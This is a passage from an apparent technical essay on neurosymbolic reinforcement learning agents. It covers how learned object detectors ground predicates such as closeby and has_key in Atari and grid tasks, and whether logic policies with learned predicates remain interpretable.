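Outside descriptions of a predicate's meaning, such as GRAIL's proxy functions or pix2pred's labels, are easy to obtain, but both of these contained mistakes. How strongly training should follow a description depends on how much reward the unintended grounding earns. If it earns the same reward as the intended one, a small penalty for departing from the description is enough to select the grounding closer to the description. If it earns more, the penalty has to outweigh the extra reward, and a penalty that strong also makes the network copy the description's mistakes.

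## Learning to detect the objects that predicates describe

The valuation function for closeby takes the positions of two objects, so an agent must locate the objects first. GRAIL learned where left_of_ladder holds, but it got the ladders and their coordinates from the game's memory. A warehouse robot has no such memory to read, so it must find the objects in its camera images.

### What the game's memory provides

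An Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, and a game has to keep the positions of its moving objects there. OCAtari, which Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues released in 2024, reads this memory to produce a list of objects with their types, positions and sizes. For each game, people worked out which bytes hold which information and wrote the code to convert them. In a submarine game, for example, one byte may hold the submarine's horizontal position and another the remaining oxygen. OCAtari can also find objects in the image by their colours, but reading the memory is faster.

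A list from memory is free of the mistakes that an image detector makes:

- A detector can miss an object. Some Atari games draw certain objects only on alternate frames, and one object can cover another, but the positions stay in memory.
- It can assign the wrong type. If it takes a monkey for the kangaroo's child, the agent heads for an enemy.
- It can lose track of which object is which. Suppose two sharks are at horizontal positions 40 and 120, and the detector swaps their labels from one frame to the next. Each shark then seems to have jumped 80 pixels.

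The effect of a missed object depends on the rule. If the detector misses an enemy, closeby becomes false and the agent may fail to jump. A missed key does more damage in EXPIL's version of Getout, which uses NotExist(key) in place of has_key. When the detector misses the key, the agent acts as if it already had the key and turns towards the door.

### How errors add up within a rule

If a rule's body has three atoms, each correct 95% of the time with independent errors, all three are correct 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time. With six atoms, this falls to 74%.

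A wrong atom doesn't always change the decision. If the enemy is far away, the body of the jump rule is false even if the detector gets the enemy's type wrong. Errors also tend to occur together. If a detector's only mistake is to miss the key in 5% of frames, all the atoms about the key are wrong in those same frames, and the rule is still evaluated correctly in the other 95%. But such an error probably lasts longer, because whatever hid the key in one frame is likely to hide it in the next.

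The chance that a rule misfires depends on the number of objects as well as the number of atoms. The jump rule applies if *any* enemy is close. If there are ten distant enemies and closeby has a 1% chance of being wrongly true for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

### Adding errors to a perfect list

In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents cope with inaccurate information about objects. Their system, NEXUS, uses rules to choose among neural skills during both training and play, whereas H2RL does so only during training. In Seaquest, NEXUS surfaces if oxygen is low or all divers are on board. Otherwise, it fights if an enemy is close. If no enemy is close, it rescues a diver if one is available and fights if not.

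NEXUS gets its objects directly from a reimplementation of the Atari games. It learns a network for each skill, each with its own reward function. GPT-4o drafted the reward functions and rules from the game manuals, and the researchers corrected them, for example by setting distance thresholds. The rules use predicates such as enemy_closeby and oxygen_low, so someone had to decide what counts as close or low, although Emunds and colleagues write that NEXUS needs no manual valuation functions.

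The next table shows average results with perfect objects. One version of NEXUS follows the rules strictly, and the other learns which skill to choose when the rules allow several.

| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers collected | Kangaroo score | Level completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 550 | 33% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 1,522 | 110% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 1,956 | 102% |
| NEXUS, strict rules | 2,229 | 12.4 | 1,030 | 84% |
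| NEXUS, learned choice | 2,186 | 10.8 | 909 | 86% |

Values above 100% presumably mean that the agent went on to the next level. NEXUS and BlendRL score about the same in Seaquest, where BlendRL's standard deviation is 1,636. In Kangaroo, both older logic agents, which use hand-written functions, did better than NEXUS. The BlendRL scores here are the fourth set for that agent, and they differ from the other three.

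The researchers then made the object data unreliable. The agent had a 10% chance of receiving an object's values from the previous step, and every value had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. When they added these errors only after training, all the agents did much worse in Seaquest, although the versions of NEXUS with rules still rescued a fairly large number of divers. When the errors were also present during training, NEXUS did only slightly worse than without them.

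In Kangaroo, all the agents improved when the errors appeared only after training. Emunds and colleagues suggest that noise made the agents explore more during training and overfit less, but that can't explain why agents trained without noise improved. Perhaps small random errors free an agent stuck in one place.

The test is mild because most objects move only a few pixels between frames, so an old position is nearly right, and no object ever disappears, changes type or swaps places with another. For real images, Emunds and colleagues cite SAM 2, a model that outlines objects in videos. It scores up to 90% on a standard measure without training on those videos. The measure averages how well the predicted areas and outlines match the true ones, so it doesn't give the probability that an atom such as closeby is correct.

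### Learning positions from reward

*Incorporating Relational Background Knowledge into Reinforcement Learning via Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming* (Payani and Fekri, 2020) was an early attempt to learn this step together with the rules. In one of its tasks, the agent has to stack up to five boxes with the blue one at the bottom. The agent receives a 64 × 64 colour image, which a neural network turns into truth values for posH(X,Y) and posV(X,Y). These predicates give the column and height of each box.

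Payani and Fekri chose positions because a relation such as on(X,Y) is harder to learn from an image. They supplied a rule that derives it:

`on(X,Y) :- posV(X,Z), posV(Y,T), inc(T,Z), sameH(X,Y).`

Here inc(T,Z) means that Z is one more than T, and sameH means that the boxes are in the same column. (The paper prints posH instead of posV in this rule, which would require X and Y to be in the same column and in neighbouring columns at once.) The rule depends on two heights and two columns. If the network gets each of these right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all four right only 81% of the time.

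The reward gradient passes back through the rules to the image network, so nobody has to label the positions. With five boxes, the logic-based agent learned the task in about 20,000 episodes, while a neural agent trained with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, took more than 130,000 and still sometimes failed. With four boxes, both agents took about 7,000 episodes.

These figures measure success at stacking, not whether posH and posV are correct. Reward could not fully determine posH, because if the rules only check whether two boxes share a column, the network could number the six columns in any of 6! = 720 orders without changing the reward. Payani and Fekri therefore added constraints, such as a penalty if the floor's height is not 0. When they wanted readable rules, they added more constraints to make the learned positions match the intended grid. They found that constraints don't necessarily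 make learning faster.

INSIGHT, which Luo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (2024), starts with more information about the objects. Large pretrained vision models find the coordinates of objects in game images, and a small network learns to predict the same coordinates. The small network then keeps learning from reward, together with the policy. This makes sense because a large vision model would be slow to run at each of the millions of training steps. The researchers tested INSIGHT on nine Atari games.

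INSIGHT's policy computes a score for each action from equations over the coordinates, without using predicates. Emunds and colleagues reprint the equations for Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. In the two equations for moving down, the largest coefficient for the opponent's vertical position is 2.8, and the largest for any coordinate of the ball is 0.15. One of the equations for moving up doesn't include the ball. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball, so its paddle's position can partly substitute for the ball's.

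This affects what the detector can learn from reward, because the gradient that reaches a coordinate grows with how strongly the policy uses it. Reward therefore does little to make the network locate this ball more precisely. When the policy uses a coordinate heavily, reward can favour a wrong value, and the vision models' coordinates then serve the same purpose as GRAIL's proxy functions.

### Predicates from a grid of symbols

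*Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) describes its agent as capable of "end-to-end predicate invention". The agent invents predicates in a task where it has to turn right and then open and pass through three doors to reach the end of a corridor. In this task, however, it receives a 3 × 3 grid of symbols instead of an image. The grid covers the area in front of the agent and already identifies each cell as a wall, a closed door and so on.

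A small network converts the grid into numbers between −1 and 1, and training pushes these towards the two extremes. After training, the researchers turn positive numbers into "true" and the rest into "false". A program then looks for the smallest set of observations that would define each resulting predicate. One learned policy is:

```
action(turn_right) :- a_5, a_8.
action(forward) :- a_2.
action(toggle) :- a_3.
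```

The program defines a_3 as "there is a closed door one step ahead", which is a good reason to toggle the door. It defines a_2 as "there is a wall in the top right corner of the view", which is an odd reason to go forward. That rule works in this corridor, whose layout never changes, but might fail in another. Baugh and colleagues call these definitions "possible", so others may fit too. The network determines when each predicate is true, and the definitions only reconstruct those conditions.

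Of 32 training runs, 26 produced an agent that reached the end of the corridor in time, and 25 of those 26 agents could be converted into logic programs that took the fewest possible steps. The conversion rounds the network's weights, which made two actions true at once for the other agent.

The invented predicates were also useful for editing the agent's rules. In one variant of the task, the agent had to toggle the goal cell from in front of it, and in the other, while standing on it. Baugh and colleagues changed the rules by hand, using the existing predicates, and the agent solved both variants without retraining. An ordinary neural agent trained on the original corridor failed in both.

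### Comparing detected objects with the true ones

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) directly measured whether its system recognises objects correctly. The system learns from recorded play instead of reward. In the paper's harder game, Two Rooms, the agent must press a button to open a door and then reach a goal in the other room without stepping on lava. A network receives the 8 × 8 pixels of each grid cell and returns truth values for six predicates: agent, goal, wall, lava, button and door.

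Each recording has only three yes-or-no labels, for whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava and whether the door opened. The individual cells have no labels, but the researchers supply the complete rules of the game, which connect the recording's labels to the cells. For example, if the agent steps on lava after moving right, the cell it moved to must contain lava. If the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, and there is no door in the way, the cell to its right must be a wall.

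A network can satisfy such rules without recognising any objects. "If the agent is here and cannot move right, the next cell is a wall" is true whenever the network predicts that the agent is not here. Andreoni and colleagues therefore stopped this training signal from changing the predictions used in the "if" part of the rule. They also penalised overconfident predictions early in training.

They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that are reported. A score of 1 is perfect.

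| Method in Two Rooms | Recordings | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3,200 | 1.00 |
| Full method | 50 | 0.98 |
| Without the early penalty on certainty | 3,200 | 0.63 |
| Without protecting the "if" part | 3,200 | 0.25 |
| Earlier logic-based method, same rules and labels | 3,200 | 0.78 |

The weaker versions used the same rules and labels, but training got stuck in bad solutions. So a network may not learn to recognise the objects even when the supplied knowledge is enough to identify them.

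Accurate detection also helped with planning. The system uses only the first image, predicts what follows from the rules, and searches for a sequence of up to 40 actions that leads to the goal. It solved 96.3% of the test cases in Two Rooms. In a variant where the door keeps opening and closing, the researchers replaced the rules for predicting the next state but kept the trained network, and the system solved 94.9%. A neural model that had learned to make its own predictions solved 7.2%.

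The perfect F1 score depends on favourable conditions. The system receives the division into cells, so it never has to find the boundaries of objects. The rules are complete and the game has no randomness. Andreoni and colleagues also assume that every predicate can be read from a single image, and note that the system would otherwise need a state containing more than the current image.

### When the key is out of sight

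A single image may not be enough to tell whether has_key is true. In another of Payani and Fekri's tasks, the agent uses coloured keys to open boxes, some of which contain further keys, until it reaches a gem. Their agent learned this in 700 episodes, or 4,500 if the level could contain a dead end, while the A2C agent had not learned it after 100 million. Payani and Fekri made the task easier by letting the agent choose any cell as its next move and supplying helper predicates for items and locks.

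When the agent is holding a key, the game displays it in the top left corner of the screen, and the researchers had the network read hasKey from that cell. Without this display, the image would not show the colour of the key while the agent carried it, so more training or a better detector would not help. An agent that reads the game's memory doesn't have this problem, because the game has to record which key the player holds.

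Baugh and colleagues include a small task that shows how a lack of memory can slow an agent down. The agent starts at position 0, the left end of a corridor, and the goal is at position 3. At position 1, the actions are reversed, so "left" moves the agent right. An agent that knows its position learns to go left at position 1 and right everywhere else, and reaches the goal in three steps. If the agent only detects walls, positions 1 and 2 look identical, and it has to choose at random there. The learned policy goes left 58% of the time at both positions and right 96% of the time at the start. It needs 9.3 steps on average, compared with 9 for the best possible policy without memory. An agent with the same detector that also remembered its last action could reach the goal in three steps.

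Showing an agent the last few frames provides a short memory. Four frames are enough to tell which way a ball is moving, but not whether the player picked up a key ten seconds ago. A recurrent network can remember for longer, but people cannot read what it stores. A reward machine can also remember that the agent has visited the key, if its designers give it a state for this. In a logic policy, the most readable solution is a rule that updates the predicate:

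has_key is true now if it was true before, or if the player was next to the key before and the key is now gone.

A second rule has to make has_key false again when the player uses the key.

Memory can make detection errors last longer. Suppose the detector misses the key in 5% of frames, independently, and the player takes 40 frames to reach it. If the agent concludes that it has the key whenever the detector doesn't find one, the chance that it makes this mistake at least once on the way is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%. Each mistake lasts one frame if the agent has no memory, but an agent that remembers its conclusion will head to the door without the key after a single mistake and won't turn back.

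Requiring the player to have been next to the key prevents most of these errors. If the player is next to the key for two frames before picking it up, the chance of a false pick-up falls to about 10%. In practice the chance may be higher, because the player is most likely to hide the key from view when standing right in front of it.

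## Whether a logic agent with learned perception is still interpretable

The rule "go to the door if you have the key" is equally easy to read whether a programmer or a network determines when has_key is true. But if the network mistakes a hidden key for a collected one, the agent walks to the door without the key, which someone who has read only the rule would not expect. Whether such an agent is interpretable depends on the definition, since researchers use the word for several properties that don't always occur together.

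### Standards of interpretability

Delfosse and colleagues count a policy as interpretable if people can read it out as rules. But they also complain that NLRL can invent many predicates without specifying what they mean, which makes its policies hard to interpret. NLRL's policies consist of rules too, so even on this view, readable rules aren't enough if nobody knows what the symbols mean.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that "interpretability" had no agreed technical meaning and proposed narrower definitions. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters to its output in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton wrote mainly about models that learn from labelled examples, but both definitions also apply to policies. They are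 still in use. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

Writing a model as rules doesn't necessarily make it simulatable. Lipton notes that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people can handle at most about seven items at once, give or take two. NUDGE's five main rules for Getout fit within that limit, but EXPIL's 101 rules for Loot far exceed it.

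How easily a person can simulate the agent also depends on the information she starts with. GRAIL has three short rules for Kangaroo, and a person who is given the truth values of the atoms can work out in seconds which action the rules favour. If she is given only positions, she first has to run each ladder's offsets through a network with 2,305 parameters to get those truth values.

Decomposability depends even more directly on the predicates, because Lipton requires each input to be interpretable on its own, which excludes anonymous features. IVNTR's P2_1 fails until somebody works out what it means. GRAIL's left_of_ladder may pass, since it has a name and people can plot it as a heatmap. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) sets a stricter standard, under which people must be able to understand every part of the model without additional tools. left_of_ladder would fail this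 standard because a heatmap is an additional tool.

Rudin doesn't think interpretability can have a single definition. In her account, an interpretable model is usually one whose form people have constrained so that it is useful to someone or fits what they know about the subject. She mainly criticizes building a second model to explain a black box. If the second model matches the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and even a model that nearly always matches may rely on different inputs.

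The rules of a logic policy escape this criticism because they choose the actions themselves, but a network that supplies the truth of has_key does not. The reader treats the name "has_key" as a very short explanation of what the network does, and this explanation can be wrong in just the way Rudin describes. She also expects interpretable models to perform as well as black boxes mainly where the data already have meaningful features, and in a logic agent with learned perception, the meaning of the features is uncertain.

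### A sceptical argument

One can put the worry as an argument with four premises:

1. To interpret a policy is to be able to predict its actions from its rules.
2. A reader can do this only if she knows in which states the predicates are true.
3. The name of a learned predicate does not settle in which states it is true.
4. The weights of the network that computes it do not show this either.

It follows that readable rules are not enough to make a policy with learned predicates interpretable.

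Suppose a policy makes the agent jump whenever closeby(agent, enemy) is true, and enemies are equally likely to be at any distance from 0 to 100 pixels. If a reader assumes that "close" means within 50 pixels but the network has learned a limit of 35, her predictions will be right in 85% of states. She will be wrong whenever the enemy is between 35 and 50 pixels away, and the policy's behaviour in these borderline cases may be exactly what she wanted to find out.

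The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Each has something wrong with it, though I think not enough in every case to save the agent. <br>

### Finding faults and changing behaviour

People use rules not only to predict what an agent will do, but also to find out why it fails and to change its behavior. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) gives a good example. Its agents, SCoBots, build on *concept bottleneck models*, which first compute a set of named concepts and then base their output on those concepts alone. A SCoBot starts from a list of objects, and fixed code computes relations such as distance and speed. A decision tree then chooses the action by comparing these relations with thresholds. In Skiing, one agent steered right because its signed distance to the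 left flag was more than 15 pixels.

In Pong, the tree unexpectedly showed that the agent chose its moves by comparing the height of its own paddle with that of the opponent's paddle, and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then found that the opponent follows the ball so closely that their heights have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

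To test this explanation, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of both the SCoBots and ordinary neural agents fell to the level of random play. Maps of the pixels that mattered most to the neural agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible and did not reveal the problem. The researchers then removed the opponent from the objects that a SCoBot could use, and the resulting agents could play both versions of the game.

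Finding this fault did not require predicting every move. Rudin reports something similar from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

So the first premise is too narrow. But finding the fault in Pong also depended on the concepts matching their names. The objects came from the game's memory, so the height of the "enemy" was the height of the opponent's paddle. Suppose that reward had trained a detector for the ball. Because the ball and the opponent's paddle are at almost the same height, the detector could return the paddle's height under the name "ball" and lose hardly any reward. The tree would then compare the player with the "ball", and a reader would approve of it. The agent would still fail when the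 opponent was invisible, and removing "enemy" from the tree would not help.

Rules remain useful for tracing a failure that someone has already noticed. If the agent doesn't jump when an enemy is near, a person can look up the value of closeby in that state. A low value points to the predicate or the detector, and a high value points to the rules or their weights. A single neural policy isn't divided this way. But the person has to look at the screen to judge whether the value is right, because the rules don't contain that information.

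### What people understand without names

People can reason with symbols that nobody has explained to them, which might seem to count against the second premise. *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?* (Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, 2017) tested this with short logic programs about family relations. It defines a program's *comprehensibility* as the average accuracy with which people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly.

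The analysis covers 78 cognitive science students who had taken at least one course in Prolog. Each student worked on four programs, which defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, each under the name "p". They answered seven questions about each program, such as whether p holds between two particular people. The rules used the names "father" and "mother" for some students and "q1" and "q2" for others. Two of each student's four programs included an invented predicate for "parent", called "p1".

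Inventing "parent" makes the great-grandparent program much shorter, as in Cropper and Morel's example, but makes the grandfather program slightly longer, because defining "parent" takes more space than it saves.

Schmid and colleagues report that people understood programs better the more compact invented predicates made them. Anonymous predicates also affected comprehension, and people who could work out a relation's familiar name tended to answer more questions correctly. This correlation doesn't show that finding the name improved their answers, since good reasoners may do well at both. But in a pilot study with 16 computer science students, some wrote names next to the predicates before answering, without being told to. Thirteen of the 16 answered everything correctly, and most identified the relations even when the rules used only q1 and q2.

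These results fit the second premise better than they fit the objection. The experiment removed the predicates' familiar names, but the students still had a family tree showing every q1 and q2 link, so they knew exactly when each basic predicate was true. A reader of GRAIL's rules sees the names without knowing exactly when each predicate is true. Schmid and colleagues compared familiar names with uninformative ones but did not test wrong names, which are the greater danger with a learned predicate.

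Rules can make people perform worse even when they know what every symbol means. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Earlier experiments by the same group had shown that reading machine-learned rules can help people classify new examples. In the game, explanations based on learned rules helped people only if the rules were short and easy to carry out. Otherwise, people did significantly worse than those who had learned without help.

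The vocabulary strongly affected how easy the rules were to carry out. An earlier program, MIGO, had only predicates for making a move, winning and drawing. Its rule for winning in two moves amounts to "make a move after which the opponent cannot win at once and has no reply that stops you from winning". With four empty cells left, checking the second half requires going through up to 4 × 3 = 12 continuations. The researchers gave its successor an extra predicate that counts *pairs*, lines with two of a player's marks and an empty third cell. The rule then becomes "make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves the opponent none", which a person can check by looking at the board. This hand-designed predicate made the policy easier for people to follow and for the program to run.

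The order in which people learn the concepts matters too. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught sorting to people with no programming background and found that participants understood more when concepts were taught in order of increasing complexity, with merging before sorting. Readers might likewise understand a logic policy better if they learned what its predicates mean before they saw the action rules.

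*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability by the share of questions about a formula's output that people answered correctly. A similar experiment could measure how much less well people can predict a logic agent's actions when its predicates are learned. One group could predict the agent's next action from its rules and a picture of the screen. A second group could also receive the truth values that the agent computed. The difference between their scores would show how much the predicates' names had misled the first group.

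### Names that mislead

Defenders of learned predicates can point out that readable code misleads people too, as BlendRL's inverted closeness function does. So even when a person wrote the code, a predicate's name is not a reliable guide to when it is true.

That is correct, but it widens the third premise without refuting it. A reader who suspects a mistake in a BlendRL predicate can open the code and find it in one line, whereas for a learned predicate she finds only a list of weights. If the predicate has an anonymous name such as P2_1, she at least knows that she has to work out what it means, but a familiar name gives her no reason to check.

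Marconato and colleagues describe the consequences for a car that has learned to treat pedestrians as red lights. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the system's explanation would be a red light that isn't there. Formal verification is also weakened, because a proof that the car always stops for pedestrians covers only states in which the predicate pedestrian is true. If the network has learned the wrong meaning for that predicate, the proof can be valid even though the car fails to stop for a real pedestrian.

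Asking people whether a rule seems reasonable will not catch this. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) distinguish *comprehensibility*, which they measure by how few mistakes people make when applying a model, from *plausibility*, which is how readily people accept it as an explanation. They collected about 3,000 judgements of learned rules from 390 people in four subject areas. People showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two areas they preferred longer ones.

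An extra condition may make a rule more convincing without making it more accurate. For example, the rule that Bueff and Belle's agent learned for Cart Pole includes a limit on the cart's position that is almost always satisfied. "Jump if the enemy is close" also sounds reasonable because of what the words mean in English, regardless of what the network for closeby computes.

### Extra information in a truth value

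A predicate can also mislead when its true-or-false meaning is correct. In a concept bottleneck model, *leakage* occurs when a concept's value carries information that the concept's name does not cover. This can happen when the value is a number between 0 and 1, because such a number can encode much more than a yes or no.

Suppose a policy should jump over approaching enemies and ignore retreating ones, but has no predicate for whether an enemy is approaching. The network for closeby receives several frames, so it can detect the direction of movement. It learns to return 0.95 for a near enemy that is approaching and 0.70 for one that is retreating. Anyone who counts values above 0.5 as true will judge closeby correct in every state.

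Let the support for jumping equal the value of closeby, let going right have a constant score of 0.80, and divide the scores by 0.2 before the softmax. With only these two actions, the agent jumps with the following probabilities:

| Enemy | Value of closeby | Probability of jumping | After rounding closeby to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| near and approaching | 0.95 | 68% | 73% |
| near and retreating | 0.70 | 38% | 73% |
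| far away | 0.05 | 2% | 2% |

The policy reacts to the enemy's direction, although none of the rules include it. Training for reward reinforces this because the extra information improves play. Leakage can therefore compensate for a missing predicate while hiding its absence.

The last column shows a simple test, which is to round the truth values and check whether the agent behaves differently. The test isn't conclusive, because rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty, such as a value of 0.6 for an object that the detector can barely distinguish. But passing is a good sign, and nearly all of Baugh, Dickens and Russo's successful corridor agents still played well after rounding.

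In Seaquest, GRAIL's values for left_of_diver contained a preference for going left, which looks like a mild form of leakage. But the network's only inputs are two offsets, so it can't pass on anything about speed, oxygen or enemies. SCoBots limit leakage further by computing every relation with fixed code. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues also left out a component, used in some other concept-based agents, that passes additional unnamed information straight to the part that chooses actions. Such a component can improve performance, but then the named concepts no longer account for the whole decision.

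### Plotting and testing a learned predicate

The fourth premise is true of weights, but people can study a function in other ways. They can plot GRAIL's networks in full, as the maps of left_of_ladder show. Somebody who has the map of a predicate can predict when it holds, and the argument was about prediction. The sceptic can then only object that a plot doesn't count as reading the model, which seems too strict.

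Constraints can make a plot unnecessary. Rudin mentions models whose output can only rise as a certain input rises. If designers constrain closeby in the opposite direction, so that its value can only fall with distance, a reader needs to know only the distance at which the value crosses 0.5. Seven tests, each halving the remaining range, locate that distance to within 1% of the full range. But the constraint would exclude some useful predicates, such as EXPIL's InvP1, which is true at a middle distance and false both closer in and further out.

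A predicate that a network computes from an image has too many inputs to plot, so people have to test it on labelled states. If a predicate is wrong in 1% of states, the chance that 300 randomly chosen states contain no error is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. So 300 correct answers in a row are good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. Testing ten predicates this way takes a manageable 3,000 labels.

The result applies only to states like those in the test, and the agent's own behaviour determines which states it meets. If an agent playing Kangaroo stays in one corner punching monkeys, the states collected from its play contain little about ladders on the upper floors. Editing the rules to make it climb will then send it into states where nobody has tested the predicates.

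In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) replaced the objects that SCoBots get from the game's memory with objects from a detector that had learned without labels. They used the memory only as a source of labels for testing the detector. The test showed that in Skiing, the detector classified many trees as the player. A rule such as "steer right if the player is left of the flag" would read the same with this detector, but "player" could refer to a tree.

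They trained agents in the other two games, Pong and Boxing, and converted the policies into rules. The table gives the rule-based agents' best average score with each source of objects.

| Game | True objects | Detected objects | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.0 | 14.4 | 9.3 |
| Boxing | 91.2 | 51.8 | 4.3 |

The detector was more accurate in Boxing than in Pong, but its errors hurt the agent far more in Boxing. In Pong, it often missed the ball with little effect on the score, possibly because the agent could rely on the opponent's paddle instead, as the earlier SCoBots did. Accuracy on labelled frames doesn't show how much an error affects the policy. Measuring that requires testing the whole agent, preferably in altered versions of the game like the one with the invisible opponent.

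### Five predicates compared

How far the sceptical argument succeeds depends on the way an agent computes each predicate.

| Predicate | How the agent computes it | What people can inspect | Does the argument succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a hand-written closeby | compares a distance with a fixed number | the code | no, even if the name is misleading |
| EXPIL's InvP1 | checks whether a distance is in a certain interval | the definition | no, although people have to guess its purpose |
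| GRAIL's left_of_ladder | a network with two inputs | a map of the whole function | only if a map doesn't count |
| lava in Two Rooms | a network that receives the pixels of a grid cell | its answers for sample cells | yes, except where tests cover the cells that occur |
| pix2pred's NoObjectsOnTop(table) | a vision-language model answers a question about an image | its answers for sample images | yes, and tests settle less |

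The entry for lava depends on the game as much as on the network. Even if each of a cell's 64 pixels could only be black or white, there would be about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible cells, far too many to test. But if the game always draws each kind of cell the same way, testing one picture of each kind covers everything the agent will see. This would not work with a real camera, which would almost never give the network exactly the same picture twice.

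When a vision-language model evaluates a predicate, the predicate's name is part of the question the model answers. Changing "NoObjectsOnTop" to "TableIsClear" might therefore change some of the answers, and so might a new version of the model. A test result holds only for the wording and model version tested. However, because these models have learned from human language, the usual meaning of the name influences their answers, whereas it has no influence on a network trained only on reward.

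The first three entries assume that the positions of the objects are given. In Getout, the rule for jumping combines closeby with type(O2, enemy). If a network determines the types from an image, a person can read the code for closeby and still not know which objects will count as enemies. GRAIL's maps have the same limit, because if a learned detector supplied the positions, the map of left_of_ladder would still be correct for the detected positions, but a person could no longer be sure that a ladder was there.
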